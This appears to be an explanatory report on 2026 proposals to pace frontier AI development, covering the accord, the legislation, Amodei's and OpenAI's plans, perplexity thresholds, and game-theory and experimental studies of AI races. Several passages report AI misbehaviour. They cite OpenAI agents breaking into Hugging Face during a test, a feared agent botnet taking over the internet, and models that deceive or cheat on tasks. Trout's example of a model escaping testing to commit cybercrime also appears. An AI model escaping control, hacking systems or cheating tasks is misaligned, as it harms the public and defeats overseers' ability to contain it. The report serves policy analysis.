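In late September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the companies at the White House meeting as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. It reports that the promises include external audits, which most labs had never accepted as a general duty.

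The accord covers more of what happens inside a company than the 2024 Seoul commitments did, but like them it is voluntary, so a company that breaks its promise could still gain an advantage over the others. The White House was considering making the accord binding, which would address this problem if the rules came with checks and penalties.

### The fight over state laws

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want uniform national standards to replace differing state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced the bill on July 23, with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among the cosponsors. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced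 AI* (2026).

The bill grew out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). A draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

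Whether overriding state laws would make the race safer depends on what replaces them. A national rule requiring yearly audits would extend Illinois's strictest requirement to the whole country and spare labs from following several sets of rules. A weaker rule would lower the minimum for every lab. California and New York can already let labs meet their duty to report incidents by following a federal rule that is at least as strict.

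The Trump administration has also tried to limit state laws without Congress. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes a White House order that threatened states with lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. New York passed its law anyway, and Illinois followed in July 2026 despite the administration's strong opposition (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The administration may be more open to federal rules, since it has considered making its own accord binding.

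## Proposals to slow down together, July to December 2026

Between July and November 2026, employees and leaders of the frontier labs proposed a way to limit how fast AI capabilities advance, something existing laws don't provide. They called it pacing, which means slowing down deliberately, without stopping, so that safety work can keep up.

### The employees' letter

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to create the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace" AI research done by AI. They wanted the world to have the option to slow down, because each company was under intense pressure not to do so alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They did not specify a limit or an inspector, since they wanted the government to support finding ways to govern the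 pace.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. These people help decide how fast their companies move, so their request for outside help suggests that competition constrains them. But signing carried little risk for them, because the letter committed no company to anything. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he wanted labs to start designing such mechanisms without waiting for the government.

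Also in July, Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed an industry standards body. Such a body could start work sooner than a new regulator. But of the industry bodies that Askell and colleagues compared, the more successful one inspects nuclear plants and is backed by a government regulator. Rival labs that used a standards body to agree on a slowdown would also risk an antitrust case.

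### Amodei's three steps

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months, a similar group of more capable agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

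He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling dangerous ones. Current models can do both, and he argued that an extra year or two to study them before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

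His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives outsiders such as METR ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how the lab trains its models as well as the finished models. Banking supervisors already work inside some banks in this way.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would need government support to be legal.
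3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, and take seriously how hard it would be to verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The second step depends on the first, because a lab has little reason to keep to a limit if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing so. METR's stay at Anthropic that autumn showed a weakness of this kind of checking. Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence that rivals would have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing why it reached them.

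That month, OpenAI also asked for shared rules on automated research while still trying to automate its own. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which it published on September 21, calls for complementary national and international standards, common measurements, and shared procedures for reporting incidents. It also lists building an automated AI researcher under the first of the company's three main goals, along with finding ways to keep people involved.

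### Five principles for a law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible American law on November 30. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, went through the details the next day. This table draws on the passages that Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes, and compares them with the state laws:

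| Principle | What it would require | Closest state rule |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a lab starts training a new frontier model or using it internally; public disclosure of serious incidents | California and New York require a public report at release, and regular summaries to the state about internal use |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or by outsiders it licenses; government power to block training, internal use or release | Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but can't block a model |
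| Embedded evaluators | Access roughly like an employee's, to check that safety practices are adequate and work as described | None |
| Speed limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | None |
| Pacing | No training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved too | None |

The main change is that a lab's duties would begin with training. Under Amodei's first principle, OpenAI would probably have had to assess the risks of the research model behind the Hugging Face attack before training it.

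The power to block a model is also new. Amodei wants a well-defined process for such decisions, to prevent arbitrary or secret ones. Lifland supports the power but expects disputes, because the science of assessing these risks is still poor. He would rather limit the computing power that labs use for AI research than block models at capability thresholds. Such a limit is probably easier to check, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a lab's safety has kept up. But it would do less to slow a lab that learned to get more from the same chips.

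Amodei wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so states could still pass stricter rules in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He also opposes letting a company escape lawsuits just because it obeyed the law.

### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI published its own proposal the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Altman and Brockman want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor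 what models do.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short comment on the post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This criticism is fair as the proposal stands. If labs can raise a limit whenever they judge their safeguards good enough, the limit restrains them little more than their own safety frameworks do.

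A shared measure would make the thresholds more definite, and OpenAI suggested one called perplexity.

### What perplexity measures

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Suppose a model reads a line of code one token at a time and assigns the next four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The product of these probabilities is 1/64. The perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.83, so the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A better model that assigns each of the four tokens a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2.

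Researchers usually report the logarithm:

$$\ln(\text{perplexity}) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token *i*. The two models in the example score 1.04 and 0.69, and lower is better.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed this measure on November 22 and published OpenAI's own scores. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI tests its models on its internal source code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do:

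| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Where OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2.0 |

These differences look small, but they accompany large changes in what models can do. Improvement has also sped up. Writing for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's scores in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

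Perplexity has one clear advantage over the computing thresholds in current laws. If a lab finds a way to train a better model with the same computing power, the model's perplexity falls, but the computing total stays the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes this point to a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus and isn't sure that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing. Mowshowitz thinks it is a good candidate for one measure among several.

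The main weakness of a perplexity limit is that OpenAI measures perplexity on the base model, before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made large gains in mathematics through reinforcement learning alone, and none of them would have changed the base model's perplexity. Pachocki acknowledges that a chain of thought does not lower perplexity. A lab that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its models' reasoning and planning by training them on more problems, letting them think longer or running more agents. Perplexity also doesn't measure safety, because a model can predict code very well and still cheat on its tasks.

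Comparing labs would also require a common test text that none of them had trained on and a way to adjust for the different tokens their models use. Pachocki admits that publishing the scores also shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, knowing more about rivals' capabilities usually makes a race more dangerous, although a shared limit might offset the added danger.

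### How the waiting period would work

Amodei's speed limit is the most concrete of these proposals. He wants to prevent models from building their own successors without anyone understanding or intervening, but he does not want to ban the small jobs labs have long used AI for, such as writing code to filter data. It is hard to define how much automation is too much, and a waiting period makes that unnecessary. Labs can automate as much as they like, as long as they don't use their newest model to do it.

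Under the proposal, a model with significantly greater capabilities would be barred from helping to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days or so. A qualified government agency could later lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would also give testers time to examine the model before it could influence its successor. Sixty days is longer than nearly all the outside tests on record.

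Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. It may lengthen the wait later. Staff could still use the model for safety research or other work during those two weeks. The trial therefore does less to contain a misaligned model than the proposal by annawang, under which a lab could use a new model only for safety testing.

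A law would have to specify which models it covers and when the wait starts. Otherwise, a lab could avoid the wait by making many improvements, each too small to trigger it. annawang suggests comparing each new version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small improvements add up. To fix the starting date, the lab would send an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the model's exact weights. The auditor could later confirm that the lab was using the version it had registered. In an emergency, such as an attack by another AI, the auditor could let the lab use one version early.

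#### How much time it would gain

Researchers keep using the previous model during the wait, so a lab loses less than the full 60 days each time. But the losses from successive models add up. Lifland estimated the total with a computer model of how AI might come to automate its own development:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
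|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of very wide ranges. The first row is for a wait that starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same computer model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both analyses rely on one model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. But if the model is even roughly right, Amodei's waiting period would gain months, whereas he wrote in September that pacing might gain a year or two.

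The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calculates that if six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, waiting 14 days for each generation gains 84 days in total. He argues that a company that might destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do.

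Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He presents the 14 days as an experiment and a small first step. Lifland, who wants a much longer wait, agrees that the trial has some value as practice. A lab that has never held back a new model from its own researchers doesn't know what it would lose by doing so or which exceptions its staff would ask for.

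### What Anthropic's delay means

Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the text-prediction stage, for its next frontier model. It had planned to start in November but will now wait until at least January, a delay of six weeks or more. It wants to use the time to better protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to safety projects. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

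Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If a lab is three months ahead and stops completely for six weeks, it loses half its lead. But Anthropic postponed only one stage of training for one model, and its other research continued. In Lifland's computer model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

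Both assessments can be right. A six-week delay can weaken Anthropic's position considerably while barely changing when somebody builds a dangerous model. A lab that holds back alone bears most of the loss, while everyone shares a small benefit. The transfer of staff may matter more than the delay, because those 100 people could do more safety work for as long as they stay in their new jobs.

### The race to the top

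Amodei has long argued that Anthropic can counteract a race to the bottom by starting a race to the top, in which developers copy each other's safety practices to win staff, customers or trust. For example, when candidates join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

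This is Amodei's own account, and he gives no figures. But other labs did adopt safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one, and the White House accord in September called for steps similar to embedded evaluators.

Amodei admits that Anthropic's lead gives it more influence but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the influence does not justify the speedup. In his view, Anthropic pushes its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety, and even Anthropic's safety standards are "woefully inadequate". He adds that a lab can set an example from second place, which Amodei concedes in a footnote. Mowshowitz also has a smaller doubt about the hiring story. Candidates may praise a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead the companies they turn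 down.

Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead to act on its principles, and that its record supports the strategy. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does this, but not always. The practices that have spread are mostly those that take a lab little time, such as publishing a framework. Other labs did not take up Anthropic's general promise to pause in the same way, and Anthropic later dropped it. By asking for a law, Amodei in effect accepts that example alone won't persuade rivals to make larger sacrifices.

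### Who gains from slowing down

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes rules to serve itself. Mandatory tests, licensed auditors and embedded evaluators would take a larger share of a new competitor's revenue than of Anthropic's. A limit on progress could also protect whichever company is ahead when it takes effect.

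In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf shares some of this suspicion but draws the opposite conclusion, that government should regulate the industry and not let it police itself. He wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and talking about a potential market worth $30 trillion.

The November plan partly answers both objections. It would give the government power to block Anthropic's own models, let states pass stricter laws, and leave the company open to lawsuits. A company that only wanted protection would be unlikely to ask for all three. But the rules could still favor Anthropic even if its motives are sincere, so much would depend on details such as which companies the law covers and who licenses the testers.

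Investors are another obstacle. The Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg describes the gap between the 14 days Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended as a sign of the pressure on labs, including from investors who want new models. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, and it announced its training delay 11 days later. So a company can delay training soon after it goes public, at least for a few weeks. A rule that covered every lab would ease this pressure, because investors could not move their money to an American rival that skipped the wait.

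### Whether speed is the right target

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the effects of AI depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on how capable the models are. They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defense. For example, if hospitals and power companies can repair their software quickly, a model good at hacking does less damage. This defense also works against open models and labs that ignore a slowdown.

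But slow adoption gives little protection when the danger starts inside a lab. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need any hospital or bank to adopt them first. Resilience also takes time to build, which is a reason to slow down. Building resilience and slowing down compete mainly for political attention, and a government could do both.

Others object that slowing down would sacrifice too much. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on a wave of investment that would be hard to restart after a pause. A temporary halt could then become permanent, and people would lose everything that superintelligence might have given them, including longer lives. Amodei also takes the loss of such benefits seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases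 within five to ten years.

This objection applies much more strongly to a pause of unknown length than to a waiting period. If a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by four months, it also delays the benefits by about four months, which would be a real loss for people who die in that time. It is harder to see why the wait would end the investment boom, since investors bought Anthropic's shares two months after its chief executive called for a slowdown.

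### China and the other labs

By the end of November, leading figures at most of the American frontier labs had supported some form of pacing. Karpf reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies compete with Anthropic, both responded favorably to Amodei's September essay. Axios reports that Hassabis also backed it. At Meta, support has come from senior staff such as chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, who signed the July letter. Supporting a slowdown for everyone commits a lab to little until somebody proposes a date and a penalty. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon a month after Amodei's essay.

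An American law would not bind Chinese labs, and Lifland criticizes Amodei for seeming to think that a slowdown in the United States alone could be enough. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. Under his plan, if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

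Amodei also wants talks with China, but he expects export controls to help preserve the American lead in the meantime. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

If American labs slow down alone, they can delay their own progress by no more than the length of their lead before Chinese labs catch up. Suppose the lead is eight months, as CAISI estimated from its tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the American labs stop, Chinese labs working at a steady pace catch up in eight months. If the American labs work at half speed, Chinese labs catch up in 16 months, by which time the American labs have made eight months of progress, so the delay is again eight months.

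That is less than the year or two Amodei hoped for in September. The true lead may be longer, because American labs have models they haven't released. Chinese labs learn partly from American models, so they might also slow down if American labs did. But the same limit applies to Lifland's plan, because a pause would use up the lead during the negotiations.

The US and Chinese governments have just begun to cooperate. Amodei praised the White House for steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help both countries respond to an accident, but it would not limit what either country builds.

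## What game theory and experiments say about racing and slowing down

Most proposals for slowing down rely on a law or a treaty, because a lab that holds back alone falls behind its rivals. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when companies that care only about profit would hold back without a law or treaty. They published it in September, the month Dario Amodei called for pacing.

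### When two companies would pace themselves

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while the more advanced company's AI is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and end both companies' profits for good. The hazard rate λ measures how likely this is per unit of time, and it can grow as AI gets further above the threshold. Pacing means developing AI exactly as fast as the threshold rises.

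A company with capability *A*, whose rival has capability *B*, earns profits at the rate

$$e^{\alpha A - \beta B}$$

α measures how strongly a company's own progress raises its profits, and β measures how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. Since α is larger than β, both companies earn more if they advance by the same amount.

Suppose the companies start level at the threshold, and the hazard is the same at any distance above it. If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β, but the hazard reduces the value of future profits in the same way as a higher discount rate. If both pace, their profits grow at only *g*(α − β), without risk. With a discount rate of *r*, the value of racing (*R*) and pacing (*P*), relative to current profits, is

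$$R = \frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)}$$

Racing is worth more if

$$\lambda < (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

The right side is the extra profit growth that both companies get from racing. A company that races gets at least *R*, whatever its rival does. So if the hazard is below this cutoff, one of them will break any agreement to pace forever.

Above a second, higher cutoff, endless racing by both companies is no longer stable. Suppose one company is slightly ahead and expects its rival to race no matter what. The leader can stay at the threshold, where it is safe, until the rival catches up. By waiting, it gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α, which is worthwhile if λ is larger than that.

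In one of their examples, Fudenberg and Koh set α to 2, β to 1, *r* to 3 and *g* to one half, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. With a constant hazard, the values are:

| Hazard rate | Both race | Both pace | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 0.9, both companies would be better off pacing, but they may still race. A company that slows down alone gives up its lead and gets only a short period of safety. Pacing lasts if each company expects the other to pace too, and to race forever once either of them races. In this middle range, public commitments and outside checks could get the companies to pace, because they change what the companies expect of each other. At a hazard of 0.3, these measures would not be enough to prevent a race.

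The lower cutoff can be very high because the companies lose only their own profits in a disaster. If racing made both companies' profits grow by an extra 30 percentage points a year, they would pace only if the hazard was at least 0.3 a year, or about a 26% chance of disaster each year. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also cared about the harm to society.

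Faster safety progress also makes pacing easier, because companies give up less by waiting for safety research. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs fall by half, to 0.25 and 0.5, and companies facing a hazard of 0.3 can now pace.

How early the companies slow down also matters. At a hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched companies already above the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 units of time. If it would take longer, they keep racing, because they would lose too much by waiting and the wait is itself dangerous.

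### What secrecy changes

Fudenberg and Koh then assume that a company's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, after a fixed delay. A company can now race in secret for the length of the delay. By the time its rival notices, the company has a lead that the rival can't close, because neither can go faster than top speed.

In the example with a hazard of 0.9, pacing can last if the delay is at most about 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, only slightly above the lower cutoff, the limit is about 0.09. Secrecy therefore undermines pacing most when the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay.

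In the 2016 race model, by contrast, knowing rivals' capabilities usually made things worse, because each team chooses its precautions only once and can use the information only to cut them when a rival is close. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to each other over time, so a company has less reason to cheat if it expects its rival to notice. Real labs also make these decisions repeatedly, so the newer model is a better guide to the value of outside checks.

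### How much of the rush comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) splits the motive to race into three parts. In its model, three labs compete for commercial leadership and share the risk of a catastrophe. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The race runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

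Delay gives safety knowledge time to build up, so in Gan's main scenario an extra month lowers the total hazard. But a lab accepts the extra month only if the reduction is large enough. With *N* labs, the smallest reduction that a lab will accept is

$$r + (N-1)r + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning. Gan sets *r* to 0.25%, π to one half and κ to 0.075:

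| Motive | Why it speeds a lab up | Size, in % a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | The lab prefers to have its profits sooner | 0.25 |
| Harm to others | The lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds, and the other two labs bear the rest | 0.50 |
| Contest | Arriving earlier takes some of the rivals' chance of winning | 7.5 |

The total is about 8.3% a month. A single rule for all three labs would justify a month's delay for a reduction of just 0.25%, because together the labs bear all of the hazard in the model and one of them wins the prize however fast they go. The model leaves out the public's losses, so "others" here means only the other labs.

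Removing the contest changes the outcome enormously:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

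The last row is closest to current pacing proposals, although a 12-month delay is probably longer than a 60-day waiting period would produce.

These numbers are much less certain than they look. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The 7.5% is therefore the value that would explain an assumed speed, and nobody has measured it. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the total falls from 8.3% to 1.7% a month, and the contest accounts for only about one percentage point of the 1.7%.

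The motives also reinforce each other, because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the hazard gives more weight to the prize. In the main scenario, removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but removing it after the other motive closes only 39%, for an average of 65%. In the 25% scenario the average is 44%, so harm to others matters more there than the contest.

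Gan also tested what happens if one lab adopts the common rule alone. Its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if every lab followed it. If every lab raises safety from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk falls only to 54%, partly because the labs respond to the lower danger by racing harder.

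More surprisingly, the labs would also slow to the pace of the common rule if they all immediately published everything they learned about making AI more capable, because no lab could then get ahead. Gan acknowledges that real releases fall short of this because they come late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what is published. DeepSeek published R1 while most of its rivals kept their methods secret, which was far from this ideal.

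### More companies, same resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes a disaster less likely if it does. In the model, when more companies share the same total resources, the industry devotes more to speed and less to safety, and the risk of disaster rises.

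In Gan's model, by contrast, each new lab brings its own computing power. If it also brings its own hazard, total risk rises with the number of labs in the cases Gan calculated, even though each lab may spend less on research. Both models give some support to mergers, or at least a reason not to break up labs. But neither settles whether a merger would be good overall, since it could also raise prices or concentrate power.

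Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found a critical market size above which companies race even though each expects to lose from achieving AGI. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI closer, but it can make AGI safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

Countries may face a similar trap. Tan's *The Suicide Region* uses a model in which each side fears that the other will move first. The model is meant to explain why the United States and China are speeding up investment in AI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe.

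### People in an AI race

Game theory models assume that players calculate correctly, but people may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a simple race game. They recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom finished, and their main analysis used 338.

Each player ran an imaginary company against one opponent. In every round, both simultaneously chose either a safe move, which took them 1 step forward, or an unsafe move, which took them 1.5. Unsafe moves also earned more points in the round. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending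 on the group.

The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and every later one, it had a 20% chance of ending. If *E* is the average number of rounds after the fifth, there is an 80% chance of playing one more round and then facing the same odds again:

$$E = 0.8\,(1+E)$$

This gives *E* = 4, so a race should last nine rounds on average. Fernández Domingos and Han mistakenly told players to expect ten. The races actually averaged 9.56 rounds.

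From the second round on, players chose the unsafe move 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, compared with 64% when it was 10%. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general appetite for risk would affect their choices, but neither prediction held.

The rules help explain why even a maximum setback risk of 90% did not deter players. Suppose an opponent plays safe for nine rounds. A player who does the same ties and gets 59 points. A player who makes just one unsafe move wins by half a step and has 110.4 points, but the setback risk of one-ninth of 90%, or 10%, lowers the average to about 99. One unsafe move is therefore well worth making against a careful opponent, who then has a reason to make one too.

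Players tended to copy each other. The odds that a player made an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after an opponent's unsafe move. A player who would otherwise have made one half the time would do so about 70% of the time in that situation.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis excluded players' first moves. After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern disappeared or reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they caution that neither proves cause and effect.

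### Language models in the same game

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. These are the shares of unsafe moves in the first five rounds for some of the models and for people:

| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
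| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

People's behavior varied widely, while most of the models showed only a narrow range. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but its mix of move sequences differed from people's.

Pham and colleagues also tried races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20% of the time when it was in the lead and 33% when it was last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But when the instructions described the company's boss as a keen risk-taker, the model played unsafe more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%).

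A model may also make sensible-looking moves without correctly working out their effects. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Showing it the immediate consequences of each move raised its share of unsafe moves from 52% to 61%. The results are therefore a poor guide to how a lab, or even the same model with different instructions, would behave in a real race.

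### Where competition makes AI safer

Competition can also push companies to spend more on safety. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's own customers from those that hurt other people. Customers leave a product that often harms them or fails. For example, a lab that stopped its models from making things up would gain a large advantage, because this problem keeps banks and other cautious customers from using AI for important work. If customers can easily switch between similar products, companies may even spend more on safety than is worthwhile for society.

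This works only for safety that customers can see. It can also fail when safety research has a high fixed cost. Suppose a $100 million project would add safety worth $1 to each customer. A company with 200 million customers would gain from paying for it, but four companies with 50 million customers each would not, unless they shared the cost.

Competition gives companies less reason to prevent rare catastrophes than to protect customers, because preventing catastrophes attracts little business and the benefit may come too late for a company that needs to grow now. Trout gives the example of a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes before it is deployed. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI had better safeguards on its products than on its research, as one would expect if competition mainly rewards keeping customers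 safe.

Trout proposes making labs buy insurance against catastrophes. An insurer loses money if a disaster happens but doesn't care which lab wins the race, so it has a reason to demand precautions from all of them. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and so has a financial interest in the idea, but the argument about customers doesn't depend on insurance.

### How well the models fit real labs

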